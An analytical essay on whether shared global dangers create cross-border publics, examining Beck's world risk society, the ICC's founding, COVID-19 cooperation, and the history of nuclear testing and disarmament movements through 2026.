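List and Koenig-Archibugi argue that people can develop cohesion by deliberating. Their example is the founding of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In the mid-1990s, one group of governments wanted a strong, independent court, another wanted a court controlled by the United Nations Security Council, and a third wanted a weak court or none. List and Koenig-Archibugi infer from the governments' arguments that the groups' full rankings of these options may have formed the same kind of circle as in the climate example.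 If so, each option could have lost a majority vote to another.

Over the next few years, officials, lawyers and campaigners held conferences and workshops to try to persuade the undecided. A coalition that grew to more than 800 organisations gave small delegations legal advice and free translations. Supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards, yet most states that had not taken a clear position eventually adopted one close to theirs. In July 1998, 120 governments voted for the court's statute, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi also give some credit to the conference chair, who put together a single package with a few concessions.

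The example makes it plausible that deliberation can produce a workable majority across borders, but the participants were governments. List and Koenig-Archibugi treat government positions as a stand-in for public opinion and concede that this is often questionable. The negotiators therefore built something closer to Wendt's democracy of states than to Held's democracy of citizens.

A group that can agree also needs institutions that can carry out its decisions. Terry Macdonald (2018), in *Democratizing global 'bodies politic'*, argues that theorists should consider this capacity when they draw the boundaries of a democratic unit, instead of looking only for the right population. The court has judges and prosecutors but depends on governments to make arrests. The United States and China voted against the statute and never joined. Archibugi and Held, who welcomed the growth of international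 criminal justice, observed in 2011 that it still concentrated on suspects no great power was protecting.

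## Beck's argument that global risks force cooperation across borders

Lupel objected that governments have no immediate interest in handing power to the institutions Held proposed. Ulrich Beck thought danger would give them that interest. In his view, modern industry and science produce hazards so large that even hostile governments have to deal with one another. *We Do Not Live in an Age of Cosmopolitanism* (Beck, 2014) reduces this to the slogan "cooperate or fail". If he is right, fear for themselves will bring people in different countries together without the prior concern for each other that Kymlicka required.

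### Risk as a catastrophe that people expect

Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, defines risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. A reactor explosion is a catastrophe, and the expectation of another one is a risk, which can change laws and elections even if no other reactor ever explodes. By "world risk society" he means a world whose people, wherever they live, are increasingly occupied with disasters that their own inventions might cause, so he does not have to show that life has become more dangerous.

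By this definition, the infants in Lima who absorbed French fallout in 1968 were in danger but not at risk, if nobody around them expected any harm. Beck does not always keep to this definition. He says that risks are "nothing at all" without mass media and symbols, but in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, he also places the world's poorest people in blind spots where the danger is greatest and nobody reports it. Like Dewey, he wavers on whether what matters is being affected or knowing about it.

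Beck gives global risks three marks:

- **They are not confined to a place.** Greenhouse gases cross borders, nuclear waste may harm people not yet born, and the chains of cause and effect in a financial crisis are too long for anyone to trace reliably.
- **Nobody can calculate them.** An insurer can price house fires because many houses burn every year, but there is no such record for a disaster that has never happened.
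- **Nobody can compensate for them.** A factory can pay a worker who loses a hand, but money cannot reverse a change in the climate.

Beck argues that when compensation fails, governments turn to precaution and try to prevent harms that nobody has yet proved possible. Global risks have these features to varying degrees. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan, for example, the operator paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation, but it needed a state rescue to do so, and the money did not give people back the towns they had left.

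People cannot see a future catastrophe, so someone has to present it to them. Beck calls this "staging", a term that covers scientists' graphs, disaster films and ministers' speeches and does not imply fraud. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) reports that when scholars met Beck in Munich in 2010, the geographer Heike Egner asked him whether people lived in a risky world mainly because he had staged it by inventing the idea of risk society, and that he partly agreed after a long pause.

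People do not have equal power over how risks are staged. Beck adapts Karl Marx's phrase "relations of production", meaning who owns the factories and who works in them, into "relations of definition". These are the rules and institutions that determine who decides whether something is dangerous, what counts as proof, who can demand information from whom, and who decides on compensation. For example, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, West Germany's federal radiation commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set a limit of 20.

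The burden of proof matters just as much. A rule can treat a product as safe until somebody proves it dangerous, or as unsafe until somebody proves it harmless. If the evidence will take thirty years to arrive, the choice of rule practically decides the case. Dewey's definition left open who deems it necessary to control the consequences. Beck answers that, in practice, it is whoever controls the relations of definition.

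### From side effects to cooperation

Beck's argument starts with the harmful side effects of technologies that work as intended. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, had worked well as cooling agents for more than four decades when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed in 1974 that they destroy the ozone layer. Beck thinks that once people expect such harm, the media spread that expectation around the world, and those who produce the danger have to answer to strangers. Governments then discover that they cannot control the danger alone and look for partners.

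Chernobyl fits this sequence well. Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a power station in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. Within five months, governments had negotiated a treaty that obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it during the Cold War. The treaty set no rules for how governments build or run their reactors.

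Beck's most detailed case is severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a viral disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. The Chinese government first played down the outbreak to keep public order, which increased alarm abroad. It then accepted outside help, and doctors in Hong Kong and other Asian cities worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) and American government scientists in Atlanta. Beck concludes that China solved a national problem by giving up some of its insistence on sovereignty. Governments later rewrote the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have required them to report any event that might become an international emergency.

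Both cases support Beck, but the governments mainly agreed to share information, which costs less than giving up an industry. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further by limiting the production of CFCs, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The three cases suggest that a shared danger can lead rivals to negotiate, but that what they agree to depends largely on the cost of the remedy.

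Beck uses the term "cosmopolitan moment" for the point at which a global risk pushes strangers and rival states to take account of one another. He cites Dewey to support his argument that a global public grows out of disagreement over the consequences of decisions, without prior agreement. Oil companies, for example, now face critics from other countries before they drill. Such a public resembles Dewey's inchoate public more than an organised one, because the critics can argue with a company but have no officials to control the company.

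It is uncertain how much the members of a global community of fate have in common. In *Cosmopolitanized Nations*, Beck and the sociologist Daniel Levy (2013) accept that people share exposure to a risk more than they share its meaning. In Bauer's terms this is only a similarity of fate, although Beck often speaks of a community. Beck and Levy argue that people in danger still have to work together to survive, whether or not they see themselves as members of one humanity.

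### Living together without wanting to

Beck distinguishes this compulsion from cosmopolitanism in the usual sense, which he associates with Immanuel Kant and with educated people who choose to think of themselves as citizens of the world. He uses "cosmopolitization" for the way lives become mixed across borders whether or not anyone wants it. In a Moscow lecture, *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society*, Beck (2012) gives the example of the trade in human organs. A rich patient may survive with a kidney that a poor stranger on another continent sold out of desperation. The transplant closely connects their lives, but the patient need not feel any solidarity with the seller or want the trade to become fairer.

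The distinction lets Beck explain why nationalism can grow, as he says it is doing in some places, while countries become more interdependent. But it also makes his claim that global risks force cooperation harder to defend. If people can depend on strangers for a kidney without considering those strangers' interests, they might also share a danger with strangers without cooperating.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote in the 1990s that worldwide dangers had already turned nations into an involuntary community of risk. He treats common danger as a reason to build laws and institutions that people could accept after open argument. Beck describes much the same situation but gives fear a larger role. In the essays by Culver and colleagues, the literary scholar Cheryl Lousley contrasts Habermas's reasoned public discussion with Beck's emotion-driven "threat public sphere". She objects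 that "enforced" cooperation leaves ordinary people no political agency, while others keep the power to produce dangers and pass them on.

In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck proposes a law of global risk that would give people who are the "living side effects" of others' decisions a say in those decisions. The proposal is close to the all-affected principle and raises the same difficulty about whom to include. Such a law also has to come from politics, because fearing a decision does not give people a vote on it.

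### Hurricane Katrina and the good that comes of disaster

In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, written near the end of his life, Beck (2015) makes the more hopeful claim that the expectation of disaster can have good side effects, just as industrial progress has bad ones. He calls this emancipatory catastrophism and divides it into three parts. First, the prospect of global catastrophe violates norms that people hold sacred. This produces an "anthropological shock", which people will remember for the rest of their lives and which changes what they think is possible. A "social catharsis" may follow, in which they connect things they had always kept apart.

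Beck's example is Hurricane Katrina, which struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and flooded New Orleans. Television broadcasters showed poor and mostly black residents whom they usually ignored. According to Beck, researchers already knew that some groups were more vulnerable to floods but had not treated flooding as a question of environmental justice. After Katrina, scholars and activists connected the floods with the history of American racism, and writers in other countries began to discuss flooding in similar terms.

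Beck's evidence for this change comes mostly from academic writing, which is a poor guide to what the wider public learned. He also cites a survey by the geographer Gordon Walker of how arguments about environmental justice spread from the United States to places such as South Africa, Taiwan and Sweden. Several of the studies in the survey date from 2000 to 2004, so Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005, cannot have prompted them. The narrower claim that Katrina changed how flood researchers think about justice is more plausible.

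The case is also an awkward example for an argument about borders. The people stranded in New Orleans and the officials who failed them belonged to the same country, and Beck's 2006 lecture describes an American quarrel over what the federal government owes its citizens. Viewers abroad saw the suffering, but they had little reason to think their own safety depended on what happened in Louisiana.

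Beck concedes that catharsis does not happen automatically. "Carrier groups", such as activists, have to explain who the victims are, who is responsible and what everyone else should do. The storm gave these groups an opportunity but did not force anyone to listen. In *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, Levy (2016) suggests replacing "emancipatory" with "cosmopolitan", which at least avoids implying that disasters set people free.

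### People who can pass the danger on

Beck recognised that risks fall unequally. He writes that catastrophic risk tends to fall on the poor, and that the people who make decisions often profit from them while others bear the consequences. He calls this "organised irresponsibility" when each institution involved claims competence but none can be held to account. He also argues that as a planetary threat grows, even the richest people become less able to escape it.

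The historian Lawrence Culver doubts that the second point cancels out the first. He notes that the German state of Bavaria was already planning for changes in snowmelt and river flow, while Bangladesh faces rising seas with far less money. Both are exposed to climate change, but Bavaria can pay for much of its protection without outside help.

This inequality weakens the idea that governments must cooperate or fail. A government that can move the danger elsewhere has a third option, at least for a while. France could test nuclear bombs in Polynesia because the fallout mostly fell on other people, whose objections did not threaten France's survival. A danger forces governments to cooperate only if it threatens the people who can stop it and they believe that it does.

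### Different lessons from the same accident

Responses to the Fukushima accident show how widely beliefs about the same risk can differ. In Beck's view, the accident made it politically risky to deny the dangers of nuclear power. The German government appointed Beck to an ethics commission, which recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Soon after the accident, Egner noticed that Sweden, France, the United States and even Japan were reacting more moderately. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015.

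Egner argues that governments with similar economies and much the same information did not see the same problem, so it is optimistic to expect the whole world to do so. Chernobyl also meant different things in different places. Gordon Winder, a geographer from New Zealand, recalls that it was not part of debates about risk there, where people worried about French bomb tests in the Pacific.

Beck expected disagreements like these. In 2006 he described Europeans who worried about the climate and Americans who worried about terrorism as living in different worlds, each side thinking the other hysterical. He called the clash between such "risk cultures" the fundamental conflict of the age. If so, worldwide attention to danger may produce rival publics, each organised around its own fears, and Beck gives no general reason why they would cooperate.

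### Fear and the strong state

Beck acknowledged that frightened people may also turn to their own government and let it do things they would normally resist. He thought that most people would choose security over freedom if forced to choose, and he warned that even Western democracies could end up with states that were both authoritarian and ineffective. He pointed to the growing acceptance of torture after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He saw the Iraq War as a case in which governments acted on a danger they could not know was real.

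Beck's SARS case has the same darker side. He quotes the anthropologist Aihwa Ong, who found that Asian governments worked more closely with the WHO but also tightened border controls, and that the epidemic gave authoritarian measures new legitimacy. More people complained that their leaders had been slow and inefficient than complained about the loss of civil rights.

A shared danger can also divide countries that already have common institutions. In his Moscow lecture, Beck described how fear of the euro's collapse had split the European Union into creditors, led by Germany, and debtors who had to accept their terms. Decisions were bypassing parliaments. He still saw openings, such as a banking union and joint European bonds. The members cooperated and preserved the euro, but the stronger side set the conditions. Cooperation between governments is therefore weak evidence that a self-governing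 public is forming.

### What would count against Beck

Beck wanted social theories to be refutable, and criticised those that no historical event could disprove. But his own theory is hard to refute. He says that global risk produces unity and disintegration at the same time, and that cosmopolitization and a return to nationalism both hinder and complement each other, so a new treaty and a closed border would both be consistent with his theory.

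Beck tells researchers to begin from what they observe, but Jong (2022) argues in *World Risk Society and Constructing Cosmopolitan Realities* that Beck's own method imposes general categories on their observations in advance. A researcher who has already decided that the world is cosmopolitan will see almost any reaction to a global danger as an example of cosmopolitanism. Jong turns to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how people with unequal money, education and connections struggle over what counts as valuable or true. In this approach, cooperation across borders is one possible result of a danger, and researchers have to find out who had the means to bring it about.

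Jong's example is sociologist Joy Zhang's study of a movement for safer food in China. Middle-class consumers built new relationships around food and borrowed ideas from similar movements abroad. Zhang found that they came together because the risk was intimate, affecting the food they ate, rather than because of its scale. This is difficult for Beck because the dangers he most hopes will lead to cooperation across borders are usually the largest and most remote.

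Some of Beck's claims, however, are definite enough to test. He writes that "Those who play the national card lose" and that no nation can master its problems alone. It would count against him if all governments recognised a danger and those that acted alone did no worse than those that cooperated. It would count against him even more if governments suffered badly from failing to cooperate and still made no stronger commitments afterwards.

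### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic comes close to the conditions Beck had in mind because it reached almost everyone within months. In January 2020 the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague in Sydney publish the virus's genome, and laboratories abroad started designing vaccines from it within days. The first vaccine the WHO approved for emergency use came from a German company working with an American one.

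Governments mostly began by protecting their own people. The WHO had advised against travel restrictions, but the Pew Research Center found that by April 2020, 93 per cent of the world's population lived in countries that restricted the entry of foreigners. About three billion people lived in countries that had completely closed their borders to everyone except citizens and residents. Germany and France restricted exports of masks, even to other members of the European Union.

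New Zealand's experience with Covid-19 contradicts the claim that countries that act alone lose. It shut out nearly all foreigners in March 2020, and fewer people died there that year than in 2019. But it later reopened, after giving most of its people a vaccine developed abroad, which supports the weaker claim that isolation could not solve the problem permanently.

Vaccine distribution fits Beck's argument less well. In April 2021 the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that almost one in four people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries. COVAX, a joint scheme to supply vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half that number. It eventually came close to two billion, which was a large achievement, but rich countries had bought their own supplies first.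 Their governments knew that new variants could arise anywhere and still judged that they could vaccinate their own citizens first.

Jong mentions the pandemic as a case in which no country could cope alone, but each reacted according to its own institutions and circumstances. The most ambitious cooperation took place where shared institutions already existed. In July 2020 European Union leaders agreed to borrow 750 billion euros together, much of it for the countries hit hardest. This resembled the joint bonds that Beck had listed as possible in 2012. The European Union and Africa agreed on nothing comparable, which suggests that the danger strengthened existing ties more than it created new ones.

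Governments did try to learn from the experience. On 20 May 2025, the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly after more than three years of negotiation. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States had announced it was leaving the WHO and had withdrawn from the talks. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share.

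After adopting the agreement, governments still had to settle the hardest issue in an annex: how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and what they would get in return. They could open the agreement for signature only after adopting the annex, and sixty of them then had to ratify it before it took effect. The agreement also rules out any WHO power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. In terms of the five conditions, the pandemic led governments to organise, but they kept the authority for themselves.

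## Nuclear weapons: what the common danger did and did not create

Nuclear weapons have endangered people everywhere for about eight decades, much longer than the few years governments had to respond together to COVID-19. If a shared danger could create a global public by itself, this one has had the most time to do so. The philosophers Karl Jaspers, his former student Hannah Arendt, and her first husband, Günther Anders, considered this possibility in the 1950s, after hydrogen bombs had made it conceivable that one war might kill everybody. They drew different conclusions.

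### Jaspers, Anders and Arendt on common destruction

Jaspers (1883–1969) thought that technology had already joined the world and that politics still had to adapt. Schelkshorn, a philosopher in Vienna, explains that Jaspers expected a struggle over whether a single empire would rule everyone or countries would build a lawful order that protected human rights. In his 1958 book on the atom bomb, Jaspers argued that treaties and inspections could not secure such an order on their own, because governments that distrusted one another would find ways round them. People would first have to change how they thought and learn to deal with one another openly and reasonably. In *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, Andrén credits him with anticipating the idea of worldwide responsibility that became common in the 1970s and 1980s.

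This makes survival depend on a change of heart in many millions of people. Jaspers says little about how that change would spread, or what a reformed country should do about an unreformed rival. He also feared totalitarian rule, which he thought would destroy the freedom that makes life worth living, so he would not rule out risking nuclear war to resist it. Two people could therefore accept everything he wrote about the danger to humanity and still disagree about whether to keep the bomb.

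Anders (1902–1992) thought the bomb had changed what it means to be mortal. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he told readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". He argued that mankind as a whole could now be killed, as individuals always could, and that this included past generations, because what they left behind would perish with the living. He took this further in theses he gave to students after a 1959 seminar in Berlin, which appeared in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. There he argued that everyone is within reach of everyone else, because radioactive clouds cross frontiers.

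Anders attributed people's calm to a gap between what they can make and what they can imagine. A pilot can kill 100,000 people but cannot picture or mourn that many. In a later passage that the website Aphelis reproduces, he wrote that this gap made another Hiroshima probable, not just possible.

If Anders was right, people will have trouble perceiving the danger at all, and perceiving it is the second of the five conditions for a self-governing public. He wanted them to stretch their imaginations and find the courage to be afraid, but each reader could do that alone. Grelz (2026), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that Anders' 1956 book anticipated Jaspers' concept of global responsibility. The claim that humanity can be killed describes a population at risk, but neither Anders nor Jaspers explains how people who feel responsible would find one another or stop a government.

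Arendt (1906–1975) came closest to the political problem in a 1957 essay on Jaspers. According to Mahrdt, she saw his vision of a newly forming human solidarity as closely related to Kant's ideal of perpetual peace. But she did not think the bomb had produced such solidarity. She wrote that technology had given all peoples a common present without a common past or any guarantee of a common future, and that their most visible bond was that one country's decision might kill them all. She called this "negative solidarity" because it rests on fear of destruction.

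For Arendt, solidarity becomes positive only when people take political responsibility, which means answering as citizens for what their governments do. She distinguished this from shared guilt, and *Arendt's Solidarity* describes her earlier opposition to the idea that every German was guilty of the war and the murder of the Jews. But she thought that responsibility for events all over the world could become an unbearable burden, and that people might respond with apathy, nationalism or blind revolt. She did not want a world state to carry it for them, because a single government with all the force in the world would be a tyranny nobody could leave, and she hoped instead for federations among existing countries.

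Arendt says little about how frightened people would become responsible ones. Her idea of responsibility also depends on people being able to influence their government. French voters could answer for the tests in Polynesia, but Samoans had no vote to use against them. Her distinction between fear and responsibility is still useful, because people can fear the same thing without having any means of controlling it.

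### Following the fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield of 15 megatons was about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout fell on inhabited atolls to the east, including Rongelap, whose people the American navy evacuated only about two days later. It also covered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing outside the zone the Americans had closed. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

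The crew came home with white ash on the deck. Japanese scientists analysed it and found a form of uranium that helped outsiders work out how the bomb had been built. Inspectors with Geiger counters then found radioactive tuna from hundreds of other boats, and the authorities had the fish destroyed. A test thousands of kilometres away now affected what people bought for dinner. In May 1954 residents of Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, began a petition against hydrogen bombs, and housewives collected many of the signatures. By August 1955 it had become a national campaign with more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of the Japanese population.

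The Marshallese had petitioned even earlier, in April 1954. Because the United States governed their islands on behalf of the United Nations, they asked the UN Trusteeship Council to have the tests stopped, or made safer if they had to continue. The Council's majority supported only precautions, and the United States went on testing in the islands until 1958. The people most heavily exposed had identified the harm and its source and petitioned the proper body within two months, but they had no authority over the tests.

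Elsewhere the effects were harder to see. Strontium-90, one of the products of a nuclear explosion, behaves chemically like calcium. Rain washed it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk absorbed some of the strontium into their growing bones and teeth. Half of it decays in about 29 years. The American government had been studying this since 1953 through Project Sunshine, whose scientists secretly collected bones from dead infants, often without asking the parents.

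In St Louis, Missouri, scientists, doctors and other residents set out to measure children's exposure to strontium themselves. The physician Louise Reiss directed a survey that began collecting children's milk teeth at the end of 1958. Milk teeth form before birth and in the first months after it, so a child's date and place of birth show roughly when and where the teeth absorbed the strontium. Volunteers distributed forms through schools and dentists, and children who sent in a tooth got a badge. By 1970 the survey had about 300,000 teeth. In November 1961 Reiss reported in the journal *Science* that strontium levels had risen in the teeth of children born during the early 1950s.

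The survey also found a larger increase, fiftyfold between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, which popular accounts often cite. This result came too late to influence the treaty of 1963, because children born that year did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Before the treaty, parents had fewer results and knew that the study was under way. The teeth measured exposure, not illness, so they could not show how dangerous the strontium was.

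The chemist Linus Pauling argued that this uncertainty did not justify further testing. In 1957 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, began a petition to end the tests, and in January 1958 they presented it to the United Nations with the names of 9,235 scientists from more than 40 countries. Pauling assumed that even a small dose of radiation does a little damage. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, answered that the risk to any one person was trivial compared with everyday hazards. The two men were partly addressing different questions, since Teller meant the risk to each person and Pauling the total harm. If the risk were one in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration, nobody would have much reason to worry about their own health, but 29,000 people would die in a world of 2.9 billion. Under Dewey's theory, a consequence can be serious enough to need public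 control even when no individual would notice it.

By the end of the 1950s, people in many countries had perceived the same consequence and traced it to the same few governments. It is less clear that they recognised one another. Parents in St Louis were collecting their own children's teeth, but Americans had paid far less attention to Rongelap. The scientists who signed Pauling's petition came closest to forming a group across borders, perhaps because they already shared journals and conferences.

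### What produced the 1963 treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, credits protests over health and the environment for the treaty. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, said much the same. His view carries some weight because he had less reason than the doctors to overstate the protesters' influence.

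But concern about fallout had been strong for years without producing a treaty. The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, partly to satisfy public opinion. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the next month it set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. In 1962 governments carried out more nuclear tests than in any other year. The negotiators also could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but a small underground one could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three.

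The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to agree on a test ban. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb. The negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, left underground tests out of the ban, and finished in under two weeks.

Public concern probably explains why governments wanted this particular limit, and diplomacy explains why they agreed to it when they did. The treaty stopped most of the fallout but left the weapons programmes largely intact, as one would expect if worry about fallout in milk had been the main pressure on negotiators. The Soviet Union, though, had no free movement to apply that pressure. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded would eventually kill about 10,000 people. When he urged Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume testing, Khrushchev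 rebuked him publicly. Sakharov and Pauling had reached similar conclusions, but they could not organise together.

The American movement lost much of its energy once the air was cleaner, as Lippmann would have expected, but testing continued. Roughly three-quarters of all nuclear explosions have taken place underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

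France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China tested in the atmosphere until 1980, and France did so over Polynesia until 1974. By then, Australia and New Zealand had brought similar cases against France before the International Court of Justice. After French officials announced that the atmospheric tests were ending, the judges ruled that these statements legally bound France and that there was nothing left to decide. The islanders' rain became cleaner, but the court did not rule on whether France had been entitled to contaminate it, and France continued testing underneath the atolls.

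### The movements of the early 1980s

In December 1979, NATO governments decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless talks with Moscow removed the need for them. The Soviet Union had been deploying new missiles aimed at the same region. Each side described its missiles as a reply to the other's, and people living between the two sides could reasonably think that neither was protecting them.

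The historian E. P. Thompson and others launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament in April 1980. It asked people on both sides "to be loyal, not to 'East' or 'West', but to each other". This was a direct attempt to create mutual recognition, and it had a large audience. At least 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, up to a million in New York on 12 June 1982, and about 550,000 in The Hague in 1983.

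American campaigners united behind a simple proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Ten states voted on the freeze in autumn 1982, and nine passed it. The House of Representatives supported a version in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate set it aside that October. West Germany's parliament voted in November to accept the missiles, and the first ones arrived almost at once. A year later President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states.

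The movements therefore failed to change the decisions they had targeted, but whether they influenced what came next is disputed. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Reagan had first proposed a similar deal in 1981, when his advisers needed an answer to the European protests and several expected Moscow to refuse. The historian Lawrence Wittner regards this as one of many times protest forced governments towards restraint.

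Defenders of NATO's decision reply that the Soviet Union bargained only because the missiles had arrived. Gorbachev's views also mattered, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista has shown that Soviet scientists with contacts abroad helped persuade him to halt nuclear tests in 1985. Demonstrations alone probably would not have produced the treaty, but without them NATO probably would not have made its offer in the same form. Soviet acceptance of that offer depended on a change of leader in a country where the protesters could not vote. The United States and Russia abandoned the treaty in 2019.

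Recognition across the Iron Curtain was also harder than Thompson had hoped. In a 1985 essay, the Czech dissident Václav Havel explained why his friends were wary of Western peace activists. Their own government put the word "peace" on its banners and jailed people who disagreed with it. Many of them saw the missiles as a symptom of Europe's division, which a campaign that ignored political prisoners would not address. People in Prague and Bonn faced much the same threat and had begun to talk to each other, but they found that they wanted different things from the conversation.

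### A ban without the countries that have the bomb

Nuclear negotiations had mostly compared numbers of missiles. After the Cold War, campaigners focused instead on what the weapons do to people. In 2013 and 2014, the governments of Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on these effects and on whether any hospital system could cope. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded by doctors in Australia, used evidence from the conferences to press for a ban. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, and the treaty does not bind countries that have not joined.

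The campaign did more than its predecessors to connect people whom different governments had harmed. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the United States bombed her city, Hiroshima, spoke for affected communities at the treaty's review conference in late 2026. In *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), Democracy Now! interviewed Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman whose father was blinded by British tests in South Australia. Although one country was at war and the other was testing its weapons, the two women could tell much the same story about the bombs. Weber thought this kind of shared memory could hold a group together after the event.

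Samoa, Fiji, the Cook Islands and Niue, which were all exposed to the French fallout of 1966, have joined the treaty. Australia went to court over that fallout but has not joined. It relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, as do Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. Past exposure to fallout evidently does not determine a government's position if it also believes that the weapons protect it.

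As of 30 November 2026, 75 states were parties to the treaty and another 26 had signed it without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Together, these states make up a majority of the world's countries but a smaller share of its people, since the nine countries with nuclear weapons contain nearly half of humanity.

The first review conference ended on 4 December. Delegates adopted a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a fallacy, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The mechanism is a modest start on what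 Dewey called systematic care, but the governments that caused most of the harm have no obligation to contribute.

Even sympathisers doubt that the treaty is changing those governments' behaviour. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference from a Washington research group, praised the treaty for strengthening the norm against nuclear threats and testing, but told delegates that they had not put adequate pressure on nuclear-armed states. The campaign has awareness of the common danger, recognition across borders and an unusually good organisation, but its treaty binds only the countries that joined, most of which had already given up the bomb or never wanted it.

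### Nuclear politics at the end of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. For the first time since 1972, no binding agreement limits the two largest arsenals.

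The older Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is in trouble as well. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and forbids its other members to have them. Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks reviewing it in New York, and on 22 May 2026 the conference president announced that they could not agree. The main obstacle was Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. It was the third review in a row to fail, and each time the immediate dispute concerned a particular region or war.

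The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and that President Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. This resembles Beck's cosmopolitan moment, because rivals acknowledged a danger none of them could survive alone. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, when it accompanied real negotiations. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including China, affirmed it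 in January 2022.

AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* (2026) quotes Swedish researchers who estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of the year, about 9,745 of them in stockpiles for potential use. They expect the long decline in warhead numbers to reverse soon.

Public opinion on nuclear weapons is mixed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 69 per cent of Americans said that the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and 10 per cent said it had made the world safer. In an Asan Institute poll the same year, about three-quarters of South Korean respondents wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. People who fear a neighbour's bomb have a good reason to want one of their own, so they can agree that the weapons are dangerous and still make the danger worse.

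In an older and harsher test of mutual recognition, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in 2015 to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. The share was about the same whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million, which is close to what Anders had predicted about the limits of imagination. People might respond differently in a real war, but their answers give little sign that decades of common danger had led Americans to value foreign civilians as much as fellow citizens.

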